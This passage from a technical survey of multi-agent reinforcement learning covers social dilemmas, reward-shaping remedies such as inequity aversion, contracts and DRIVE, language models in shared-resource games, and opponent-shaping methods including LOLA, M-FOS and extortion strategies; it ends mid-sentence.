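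D'Andrea and Light prove that two ordinary learning methods approach this set. The first is an actor-critic method in which each player observes everyone's actions but only its own rewards. The second is the policy-gradient method that Leonardos and colleagues studied in potential games, in which each player observes only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. The second method's expected error falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so cutting the error to a tenth takes at most about 1,000 times as many episodes. Both proofs cover policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

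This set can be much larger than the set of stationary equilibria. In one of their examples, two players decide whether to invest in making a good state more likely. In the bad state, a player wants to invest only if the other invests less than half the time. In a stationary equilibrium, either one player always invests and the other never does, or each invests half the time. The learners' policies can instead keep changing, with the players taking turns doing most of the investing. Their long-run averages can fall anywhere in a region around the three equilibria. For example, each player might invest one third of the time.

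D'Andrea and Light also prove that, for every point in the set, some learning process of this general type leads to it, so a narrower prediction would need further assumptions about the learners. One weakness of the test is that it considers only a change to the current action, so a player might still gain by changing its policy permanently.

The gap narrows when there are many players and each has little influence on the next state, as in traffic or a shared fishery. If each player's influence is inversely proportional to the number of players, the learners' average behaviour comes close to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, and the error shrinks at the same rate as the influence. The hardness proofs use two-player games, where one player's action can determine the next state.

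## Social dilemmas and changes to the rewards

Learners can reach an equilibrium without difficulty and still end up with an outcome that all of them dislike, as when both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give exact conditions for such social dilemmas when two players each cooperate or defect in a matrix game. Let $R$ be the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

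- $R > P$, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- $R > S$, so a cooperator prefers a partner who cooperates too;
- $2R > T + S$, so cooperating together beats taking turns to exploit each other;
- $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the narrow lane (a game of Chicken) and the stag hunt all meet these conditions with the rewards used earlier. In the lane, cooperating means pulling over.

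| Game | $R$ | $T$ | $S$ | $P$ | Greed, $T-R$ | Fear, $P-S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Chicken** | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, trust is enough to get both hunters to cooperate, because a hunter who trusts the other to hunt the stag wants to do the same. In Chicken, trust makes things worse, because a driver who expects the other to swerve will keep going straight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever a player expects the other to do.

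### Cooperation as a policy

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action. But a fishing crew that wants to preserve its fishing ground must make thousands of small decisions, few of which are cooperative or selfish on their own. Leibo and colleagues therefore classify policies, rather than single actions, as cooperative or defecting. They choose a set of each kind in a Markov game, play policies from these sets against each other, and use the average returns as $R$, $T$, $S$ and $P$. If these values meet the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

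To sort the policies, the researchers need a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two cut-off points. Policies between the cut-offs count as neither cooperative nor defecting. Whether a game is a dilemma can therefore depend on how the researchers measure cooperation as well as on the rewards.

They tested the idea with two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but the shooter then has all the apples to itself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there.

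Leibo and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners on many versions of each game. In Gathering, agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, removing the rival brings no benefit. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or the capture distance was longer. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

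Most of the Gathering versions that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and so were some of the Wolfpack versions. A matrix model would treat these versions of the two games as the same problem. But larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks are better at learning the harder behaviour. In Gathering that is defecting, because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack it is cooperating, because hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. If so, network size should stop mattering once a network can learn both behaviours, so the result does not imply that agents will keep getting more aggressive as networks grow.

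Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more in both games. This is surprising because, in the theory of repeated games, patience usually makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, though, firing takes time now but brings extra apples later, so patient agents have more reason to do it.

### A commons and a public good

Larger groups face two common kinds of dilemma. In a commons dilemma, each agent has an incentive to take too much of a shared resource. In a public goods dilemma, each has an incentive to let others provide something that benefits everyone. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues built a five-agent game of each kind in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

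In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip completely never recovers. An agent that spares the last few apples in a patch gives up their full value now, but the other four agents can take most of the later growth. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents remove waste from a body of water some distance from the apples. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does better by staying with the apples while another cleans. In both games, agents can also fine one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

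Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram because a two-by-two table can't describe the choices of five agents. The diagram plots the average return from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. They altered the games during training to obtain cooperating and defecting policies. For example, they produced cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas.

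Ordinary learners did badly in both games. To do well, they have to change their behaviour as a group and connect picking an apple now with a shortage much later. The remedies below are all meant to help by changing the agents' rewards.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

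Here $r_i$ is the agent's ordinary reward, $N$ is the number of agents, and $e_j$ is a running total of agent $j$'s rewards that gives less weight to older ones. The first penalty applies when others are ahead and resembles envy, while the second applies when the agent itself is ahead and resembles guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt reduces the lone defector's reward from 5 to $5 - 5\beta$. If $\beta$ is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so greed is no longer a reason to defect. Envy reduces the exploited cooperator's reward below 0, which strengthens fear as a reason to defect. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however guilty or envious the players are.

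The experiments used five agents and showed a similar difference between the two penalties. In Cleanup, with guilt, two agents regularly removed large amounts of waste and the group's total return rose, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could make the whole group harvest sustainably by fining those who took too much. The fines cancelled much of the benefit to the group.

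Both penalties seem to work by giving agents an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The agents do not need to agree to anything, because the designer builds the penalties in, but each agent must be able to see what the others earn. Guilt leaves agents open to exploitation, so it works only if most of the group has it.

### A reward for influence

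Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for affecting what others do. The bonus for agent $k$ is

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{KL}\big(\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;,\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big)$$

where $s_j$ is what agent $j$ observes. The first distribution is what $j$ is likely to do given $k$'s actual action, and the second is the average over the actions $k$ might have taken. Suppose $j$ would on average walk to the apples half the time, but does so with probability 0.9 after what $k$ just did. The bonus is then about 0.37. If $k$'s action makes no difference to $j$, the bonus is zero.

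One agent trained this way in Cleanup moved only when going for an apple, so others that could not see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had grown. The table gives the group's total reward in three versions of the method. In the first, $k$ has access to $j$'s policy. In the second, agents influence one another through messages. In the third, each agent predicts the others' reactions from their past actions.

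| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learning** | 89 | 485 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 275 | 750 |
| **Influence, with access to policies** | 190 | 1,073 |
| **Influence, through messages** | 166 | 951 |
| **Influence, with predicted reactions** | 392 | 588 |

Each version did better than inequity aversion in one game and worse in the other. Only the designer has to choose the influence bonus, and in the third version the agents need to see only one another's actions. But the formula does not favour helpful influence over harmful influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the result may depend on the environment. Messages reduce this risk because a listener can ignore those that do not help it.

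### Gifts and payments

In the remedies so far, the designer changes the rewards. Agents can also change them by giving part of their own reward to others. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that, in a game played once, gifting cannot change which outcomes are equilibria in which no agent randomises. A gift reduces the giver's reward by the same amount whatever the others do, so keeping the reward is always better. Gifts therefore cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

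Changes to the rewards may still affect which equilibrium learners reach. Wang and colleagues tested a stag hunt in which hunting together earns each player 2 and foraging earns 1. They varied the penalty for hunting alone and trained 1,024 pairs of deep Q-learners on each version. The table shows how often both players in a pair learned to hunt.

| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts of 10 |
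|---|---|---|
| **−2** | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| **−6** | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| **−10** | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that early gifts make hunting less risky. But players choose their gifts and their actions at the same time, so a gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages, and it cannot make hunting more attractive relative to foraging. More likely, the extra actions, which reduce the giver's reward, change the course of early learning. Most pairs still failed to learn to hunt.

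An agent can change another agent's incentives by giving it a reward that depends on what it does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, use a game called the Escape Room to show why this is hard to learn. One of two agents must pull a lever, and take a penalty of 1, so that the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. Unless the other agent shares some of its reward, neither has an incentive to pull the lever. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this badly if giving a reward is simply added to the list of actions. The reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after several updates, usually in later episodes, so the giver gets no sign that it was worthwhile.

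Their method, LIO, gives each agent a separate payment rule and trains it in four steps:

1. The agents play, and each pays the others according to its rule.
2. Every agent updates its policy using its own rewards and the payments it received.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent changes its payment rule in the direction that would have raised its own reward from the game in the second round, minus a penalty for the amount it paid.

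The fourth step requires a model of how the recipients learn, so the method is a form of opponent shaping. In the Escape Room, the two agents came close to the best possible total of 9. Agents with a simple action for giving rewards sometimes did too, but their results varied widely between runs. In a version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

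Recipients cannot refuse a reward from another agent, so the giver alone decides whether to give it. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. Together, the two scored more than under mutual defection but less than if both had cooperated. Yang and colleagues say that preventing agents from using rewards to exploit others remains an open problem.

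### Contracts that everyone must accept

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree on transfers of reward before they play. One agent proposes a contract that specifies which agent gives reward to which other agent, and in which circumstances. If every agent accepts, the transfers apply for the whole game. If any agent refuses, all of them play with the original rewards.

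Suppose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes a defector pay the other player 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. A lone defector now gets 2.5 instead of 5, and a lone cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and the new rewards equal the shared part of the game in the decomposition described earlier. Both players should sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

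Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the agents see the full state, one agent makes the proposal and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the largest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating from any state, which rules out empty threats. The proof also shows that the proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept and keeps the rest. In the dilemma, it could demand a payment of 2 for signing and end up with 5, leaving the other player with 1. Limiting the transfers would make the division fairer but might prevent the best outcome. Letting several agents make proposals can also lead to worse results.

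The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In Harvest, the contract required an agent that took an apple from a sparse area to give some of its reward to the others. In Cleanup, the others gave some of their reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. Standard reinforcement learning often failed to find good contracts in these two games. The researchers had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts for most of the training, so that they learned the value of each contract before they had to propose or accept one. With this change, the total reward matched or exceeded that of a single central learner in nearly every test of the more complex games.

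Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the contract templates by hand, and they already knew what caused the problem in each game. The agents had to choose only the size of the transfer. In a less familiar problem, the hardest part may be finding out what to reward.

Other contracts commit agents to actions, as in the three-player alliance games discussed earlier. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also favors reward transfers over these contracts, because contracts about joint actions can be hard to specify and enforce. Transfers can also get an agent to take an action that would otherwise leave it worse off, such as cleaning in Cleanup.

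### When the rewards change

A fixed payment can stop working if the rewards change. If all rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma become ten times as large, a fine of 2.5 no longer deters anyone, since a defector gains 20 by exploiting a cooperator. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* with DRIVE, a method that calculates the transfers from the rewards.

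An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own. Suppose a defector in the dilemma reports 5 to a cooperator who has been getting 0. The cooperator replies with −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Defecting no longer benefits the defector, and this still holds if all the rewards are ten times larger.

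Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO, inequity aversion and MATE, a method with fixed payments. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the coin games and Harvest. The researchers then varied the rewards during training. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation when rewards grew steadily, shrank or jumped, and recovered quickly from occasional dips when they fluctuated. MATE sustained cooperation only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and LIO only in the four-agent coin game. All agents' rewards changed in the same way at the same time, so the tests did not cover cases where one agent's rewards change and another's do not.

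Every agent has to follow the procedure and report truthfully. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can get an innocent agent punished. They also argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by not reporting its reward. But in the two-player dilemma, a defector that reports nothing keeps its reward of 5, so a selfish agent would have a reason not to report.

### Is it still the same dilemma?

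All of these methods are open to the objection that changing the rewards changes the game. Agents that cooperate under the new rewards may have solved an easier problem instead of the original dilemma. The table shows each player's reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma after three of the changes.

| Version | Both cooperate | Defects alone | Cooperates alone | Both defect | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
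| **Original** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| **Guilt with $\beta = 0.5$, no envy** | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | Fear |
| **Contract with a fine of 2.5** | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Neither |
| **DRIVE** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Neither |

The objection holds for these tables. Guilt turns the dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, and the other two changes make cooperation the best action whatever the other player does. Altmann and colleagues themselves say that DRIVE turns the dilemma into a coordination game. They consider this normal reward design, which is a good answer if one designer controls all the agents. Such a designer wants good results by the original measure and can train the agents with any rewards that produce them.

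If the agents have different owners, it matters whether a selfish agent, one that cares only about the original rewards, would choose the change. A selfish agent would not choose guilt, because a guilty player gets 3 instead of 5 against a cooperator and still defects against a defector, while a selfish partner has no new reason to cooperate. Selfish players do choose to sign contracts when signing is itself a move in a larger game. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument for payments. They think it is too restrictive to assume that agents cannot alter one another's rewards, since people routinely do so with incentives and sanctions.

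In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, transfers happen automatically, so an agent can't break a contract. Outside a simulation, somebody has to observe what the agents do and collect the payments. Creating a system to do this can also be a public goods dilemma, because everyone benefits from it but each agent would prefer that others paid for it. Agents can also sustain cooperation without any change to the rewards, by responding in kind to what others do.

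### Individual return or group welfare

Researchers often measure progress by adding up all the agents' rewards, but Jaques and colleagues found that this total can be high even when an agent gets nothing. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the total was very high because fewer agents were depleting the trees. The researchers excluded these runs from their main results. They also trained agents to maximise a mixture of their own reward and everyone else's. This raised the total in Cleanup, but in every solution that scored above 20 points, at least one agent's reward was zero or negative.

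One way to deal with this is to multiply the total return by a measure of equality. Jaques and colleagues used $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is 0 when all agents earn the same. Their influence methods still outperformed ordinary learning. Hughes and colleagues reported sustainability and the number of apples eaten alongside the total return, which revealed the reward lost to fines in Harvest.

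Scoring each agent by its own return creates the opposite problem, because a successful free-rider gets a high score. The issue arises in Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021. Researchers train a group of agents in one of its games, then place some of them among unfamiliar partners. The score is the average return of these agents, excluding their partners. In some tests they form the majority, so they must cooperate with one another to score well. In others, one or a few join an established group, and if that group cooperates unconditionally, the highest score may go to an agent that exploits it.

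An individual score makes sense for measuring how well an agent serves its owner among strangers. Group welfare is more relevant to someone deciding which agents to allow into a shared system. But a total of all the agents' rewards depends on the units of each agent's rewards, as the coco value does.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) separates the payoff, which the game determines, from the reward, which the algorithm learns from. Its 20 environments model relationships that are partly cooperative and partly competitive, such as a joint venture between rival firms. A researcher can train the same algorithm on its own payoff, on a mixture that includes its partners' payoffs, or on a cooperative reward, and compare the results. This comparison is relevant to the objection above because it shows how changing the reward affects payoffs when the game stays the same.

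Pant and Yu tested 16 learning algorithms in every environment with all three kinds of reward. They also provide reference policies based on game theory, so researchers can compare what the agents learned with a calculated solution. In all 20 environments, however, an agent acts by choosing a single number, so it does not have to learn how to carry out cooperation. The need to learn this separated Gathering from Wolfpack. Melting Pot's games take place on grids and test this ability, but their equilibria are much harder to calculate.

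### Language models in shared-resource dilemmas

Language models can play such games without being trained on them. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested groups of five in GovSim, a simulation in which the agents share a resource and can talk to each other. In one version they fish a lake that holds 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons again. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake stays full, and if each takes 20, it is empty after the first month. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, the lake recovers to only 80 tons. Even if all five then catch 4 tons less for a month to let the lake refill, that agent has caught 6 tons more over the two months than if it had taken 10 in each.

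Most models soon exhausted the resource, and even the best made it last a full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The groups did better when the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The prompt changed the agents' behaviour without changing their rewards.

More reasoning does not always make models more cooperative. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points to keep or put into a common pool, which was doubled and shared equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20% of the time. In repeated games, groups that included more reasoning models earned less in total. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported a similar pattern the same year in a game where agents could also join a group that allowed punishment. The o1 models cooperated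 poorly, while some models without extended reasoning kept cooperation high.

GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two models' training differed in other ways. Li and Shirado's other experiments give better evidence of that effect because they used only GPT-4o and changed only the prompt. GPT-4o contributed less when the researchers asked it to reason step by step or to reflect on its answer first.

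## Learners that influence how others learn

Players who meet repeatedly can change one another's behaviour without payments or contracts. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates this with a small game. The table lists player 1's reward first.

| | 2: Left | 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **1: Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **1: Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

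Down is player 1's dominant action, since it earns one point more than Up whatever player 2 does. But if player 1 always plays Down, a player 2 who is learning will settle on Left, and players 1 and 2 will earn 2 and 1 points respectively. If player 1 keeps playing Up, player 2 learns to play Right, and they earn 3 and 2. Player 1 gives up one point per round by playing Up, but gains two from player 2's switch to Right. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching.

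Some standard learning goals do not account for a player's ability to teach others. Regret, for example, is calculated as if the other player's actions were fixed. Suppose two players cooperate for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 300 each. Constant defection against the same 100 acts of cooperation would have earned 500, so each player has a regret of 200. But if the partner was playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action, constant defection would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total.

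Defecting is better by at least 1 in every round under the regret calculation, so a learner's average regret can vanish only if it almost stops cooperating. Shoham and colleagues therefore say that no-regret learning requires constant defection in the repeated dilemma.

### Following the gradient through the other player's update

Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how one's own behaviour changes what others learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. A naive learner treats the other player's policy as fixed and follows the gradient of its own return:

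$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

A LOLA player expects the other player to take one naive step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$, and tries to maximise $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$. If that step is small, the update becomes

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

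The last term accounts for player 1's influence on player 2's learning. In this term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how player 1's return changes with player 2's policy, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how player 1's policy changes the gradient that player 2 follows. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that lead player 2 to learn in ways that increase player 1's return.

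In the game above, let $p$ be the probability of Up and $q$ the probability of Right. Then $V_1 = 2 + 2q - p$ and $V_2 = 1 - p - q + 3pq$. Player 1's ordinary gradient is $-1$, so a naive learner always moves towards Down. LOLA also counts the effect of $p$ on player 2's next step. Each unit of $p$ adds 3 to player 2's gradient, so it adds $3\eta$ to $q$ if player 2's step size is $\eta$. Player 1 gains 2 per unit of $q$, so its LOLA gradient is $-1 + 2 \cdot 3\eta = -1 + 6\eta$. Player 1 therefore moves towards Up if it expects player 2's step size to be above $1/6$.

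### Tit-for-tat and coloured coins

Foerster and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so in a single round neither player can affect the other's incentives, and the shaping term is zero. In the repeated game, a player can affect the other's incentives by reacting to the previous round. Each policy therefore consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

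Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. LOLA learners that estimated the gradients from sampled games averaged −1.17.

The coin game requires longer sequences of actions. A red and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA players took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each player had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour. If a fraction $s$ of the coins go to the matching player, the pair gains $2s-1$ points per coin on average. The two LOLA versions therefore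 gained about 0.6 and 0.2 points per coin, out of a possible 1.

A player in the repeated dilemma also did better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner used. The switch raised its average reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. Looking a level further ahead did not help, since a version that anticipated a LOLA update averaged −1.17 against ordinary LOLA.

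### When both players expect to lead

LOLA requires the other player's rewards and learning rule, and either its policy or an estimate of it. It accounts for only one small learning step by the other player, and the second derivatives in its update are noisy when estimated from samples. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is also inconsistent, because when two LOLA players learn together, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner.

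Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show how this can harm both players. Two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. They want to minimise the losses

$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

because pedalling forwards is easier but the forces have to balance. At every equilibrium $x + y = 1$, and the two losses sum to zero. LOLA moves the riders away from these points, since each pushes harder in the expectation that the other will yield. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at $x+y = 4/3$, where the losses sum to about 0.89.

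Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the shaping term near points where learning should stop and when the term conflicts with a more cautious update. The cautious update accounts for the other player's expected step but isn't designed to influence it. Learners that use only this update converge reliably but mostly defect in the repeated dilemma, so the shaping term seems to produce the cooperation there. Stable Opponent Shaping plays tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

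*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports a worse failure in a game of Chicken where a collision gives each driver a reward of −100. Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, by driving straight until the other driver learned to swerve. When two LOLA drivers played each other, they averaged −85.96.

### Learning to shape from experience

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, needs no formula for how the other player learns. It treats the whole learning process as a longer game, in which each step has three parts:

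1. The players play an episode with their current policies.
2. The other player updates its policy by its own method.
3. M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next episode, using the policies or the play it has observed.

In the matrix games, M-FOS trains to maximise its total return over 100 such steps, so it can accept early losses if they lead the other player to learn something that increases M-FOS's later returns. This training requires repeating the process many times with new learners of the same kind, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible elsewhere.

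In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which got −2.14. The learner could have got at least −2 by always defecting, but it did worse because M-FOS kept changing its policy before the learner had caught up. M-FOS also averaged −0.73 against LOLA, which got −2.09, so LOLA was easier to exploit than the earlier tests had suggested. M-FOS learned this exploit when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm, but training it with PPO led to scores of −1.03 and −1.02.

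Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that M-FOS gives too little weight to its long-term influence. A naive learner usually updates its policy from a batch of games. With a batch of 100, a shaper's action in one game has only a small effect on the update, but the update changes how the learner plays all 100 games in the next batch. Their method, COALA-PG, credits the action with the later results of the whole batch.

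In one version of the repeated dilemma, COALA-PG agents encouraged naive learners to cooperate early on and exploited them towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less. In a two-player version of Cleanup, COALA-PG agents got naive partners to clean more and fire their beams less often. The partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, so a naive learner can be better off with a skilled shaper, even one that exploits it, than with a less skilled one.

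### How extortion works

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a fixed policy in the repeated dilemma can make cooperation profitable for a partner while keeping most of the gains. With the usual rewards of 3, 5, 0 and 1, one such policy cooperates with the following probabilities:

| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 1/2 |
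| **Only the partner cooperated** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner's average reward exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does. If the partner always defects, both get 1. If the partner always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extortioner gets about 3.73. A partner that cares only about its own reward therefore learns to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains more. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a learner that always found its best response, M-FOS discovered a policy close to extortion.

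If two players both use this policy, each ends up with 1, because they can't both be three times as far above 1 as the other. This gives them a reason to become more generous. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to extort naive learners, then let two of them learn against each other, and their policies became cooperative. An extortion policy rewards cooperation to some extent, so each agent led the other to cooperate more.

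### Why the mix of partners matters

This path to cooperation depends on whom the agents meet in training. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents cooperated when they trained in a group that included naive learners, but could not escape mutual defection without them. Naive learners change quickly enough for an agent to see how its behaviour affects what they do next, which gives it a reason to stop defecting. The agent learns to extort them, and meeting other learning-aware agents then turns this extortion into cooperation. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents in a similar order, starting with naive partners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. The agents ended up playing tit-for-tat.

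The same analysis explains why two LOLA players learn to cooperate when they look a few steps ahead, but try to extort each other and both earn little when they look 20 steps ahead. Each player imagines a naive learner that starts with its real partner's policy. After a few steps this learner still resembles the partner, but after 20 it has become easy to exploit, unlike the real partner. Looking further ahead therefore makes the prediction worse if the partner is also a shaper.

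Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the same effect without separate naive learners. Their agents use a network that takes in the full history so far of a 100-round repeated dilemma. They play half their games against one another and half against fixed policies with five random probabilities. The agents aren't told which kind of partner they have, so they learn to work this out during the game and adapt.

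An agent that adapts within a game can be extorted, just like a naive learner that adapts between games. When Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained another against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extortioners then moved each other towards cooperation. Agents trained with the full mixture of partners, including fixed policies, reached cooperation directly. They fell back into mutual defection if the researchers told them whom they faced or removed the fixed policies from training.

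The agents could not influence the fixed partners, but these partners gave them a reason to learn how to adapt. Outside training, trying to teach a partner that does not learn is a waste. In the game with Up and Down, if player 2 always plays Left, player 1 earns one point less each round by playing Up instead of Down, and player 2's behavior stays the same. LOLA's formula cannot account for this, because it assumes that the other player will respond.

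Weis and colleagues tested only the repeated dilemma. A player who knows which round is last should defect in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. They say that their small networks behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might not.

### More than two players

Each player has less influence in a larger group, and several others may have to change before anyone benefits. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping with LOLA and Shaper in four kinds of game with three to five players. Shaper is a simplified form of M-FOS, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023). One shaper among naive learners often raised the group's total reward, but the advantage shrank as the number of players grew. In the three-player games, Shaper also exploited its partners.

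A game's difficulty depends on how many cooperators it requires as well as how many players it has. In one of the games, everyone benefits if at least three players give up some reward. If all players choose at random whether to do so, they succeed 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so the task is easier for the larger group.

Adding shapers had mixed effects. In a game where one player has to clear snow for everyone, more shapers helped because they could settle on a naive learner to do the work. In the repeated dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When more than half were shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. Two shapers coordinated successfully in three-player versions of the games that need a majority, but larger groups did not.

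### Shaping language models

LOLA is impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It keeps the usual policy-gradient update but replaces agent 1's advantage at time $t$ with

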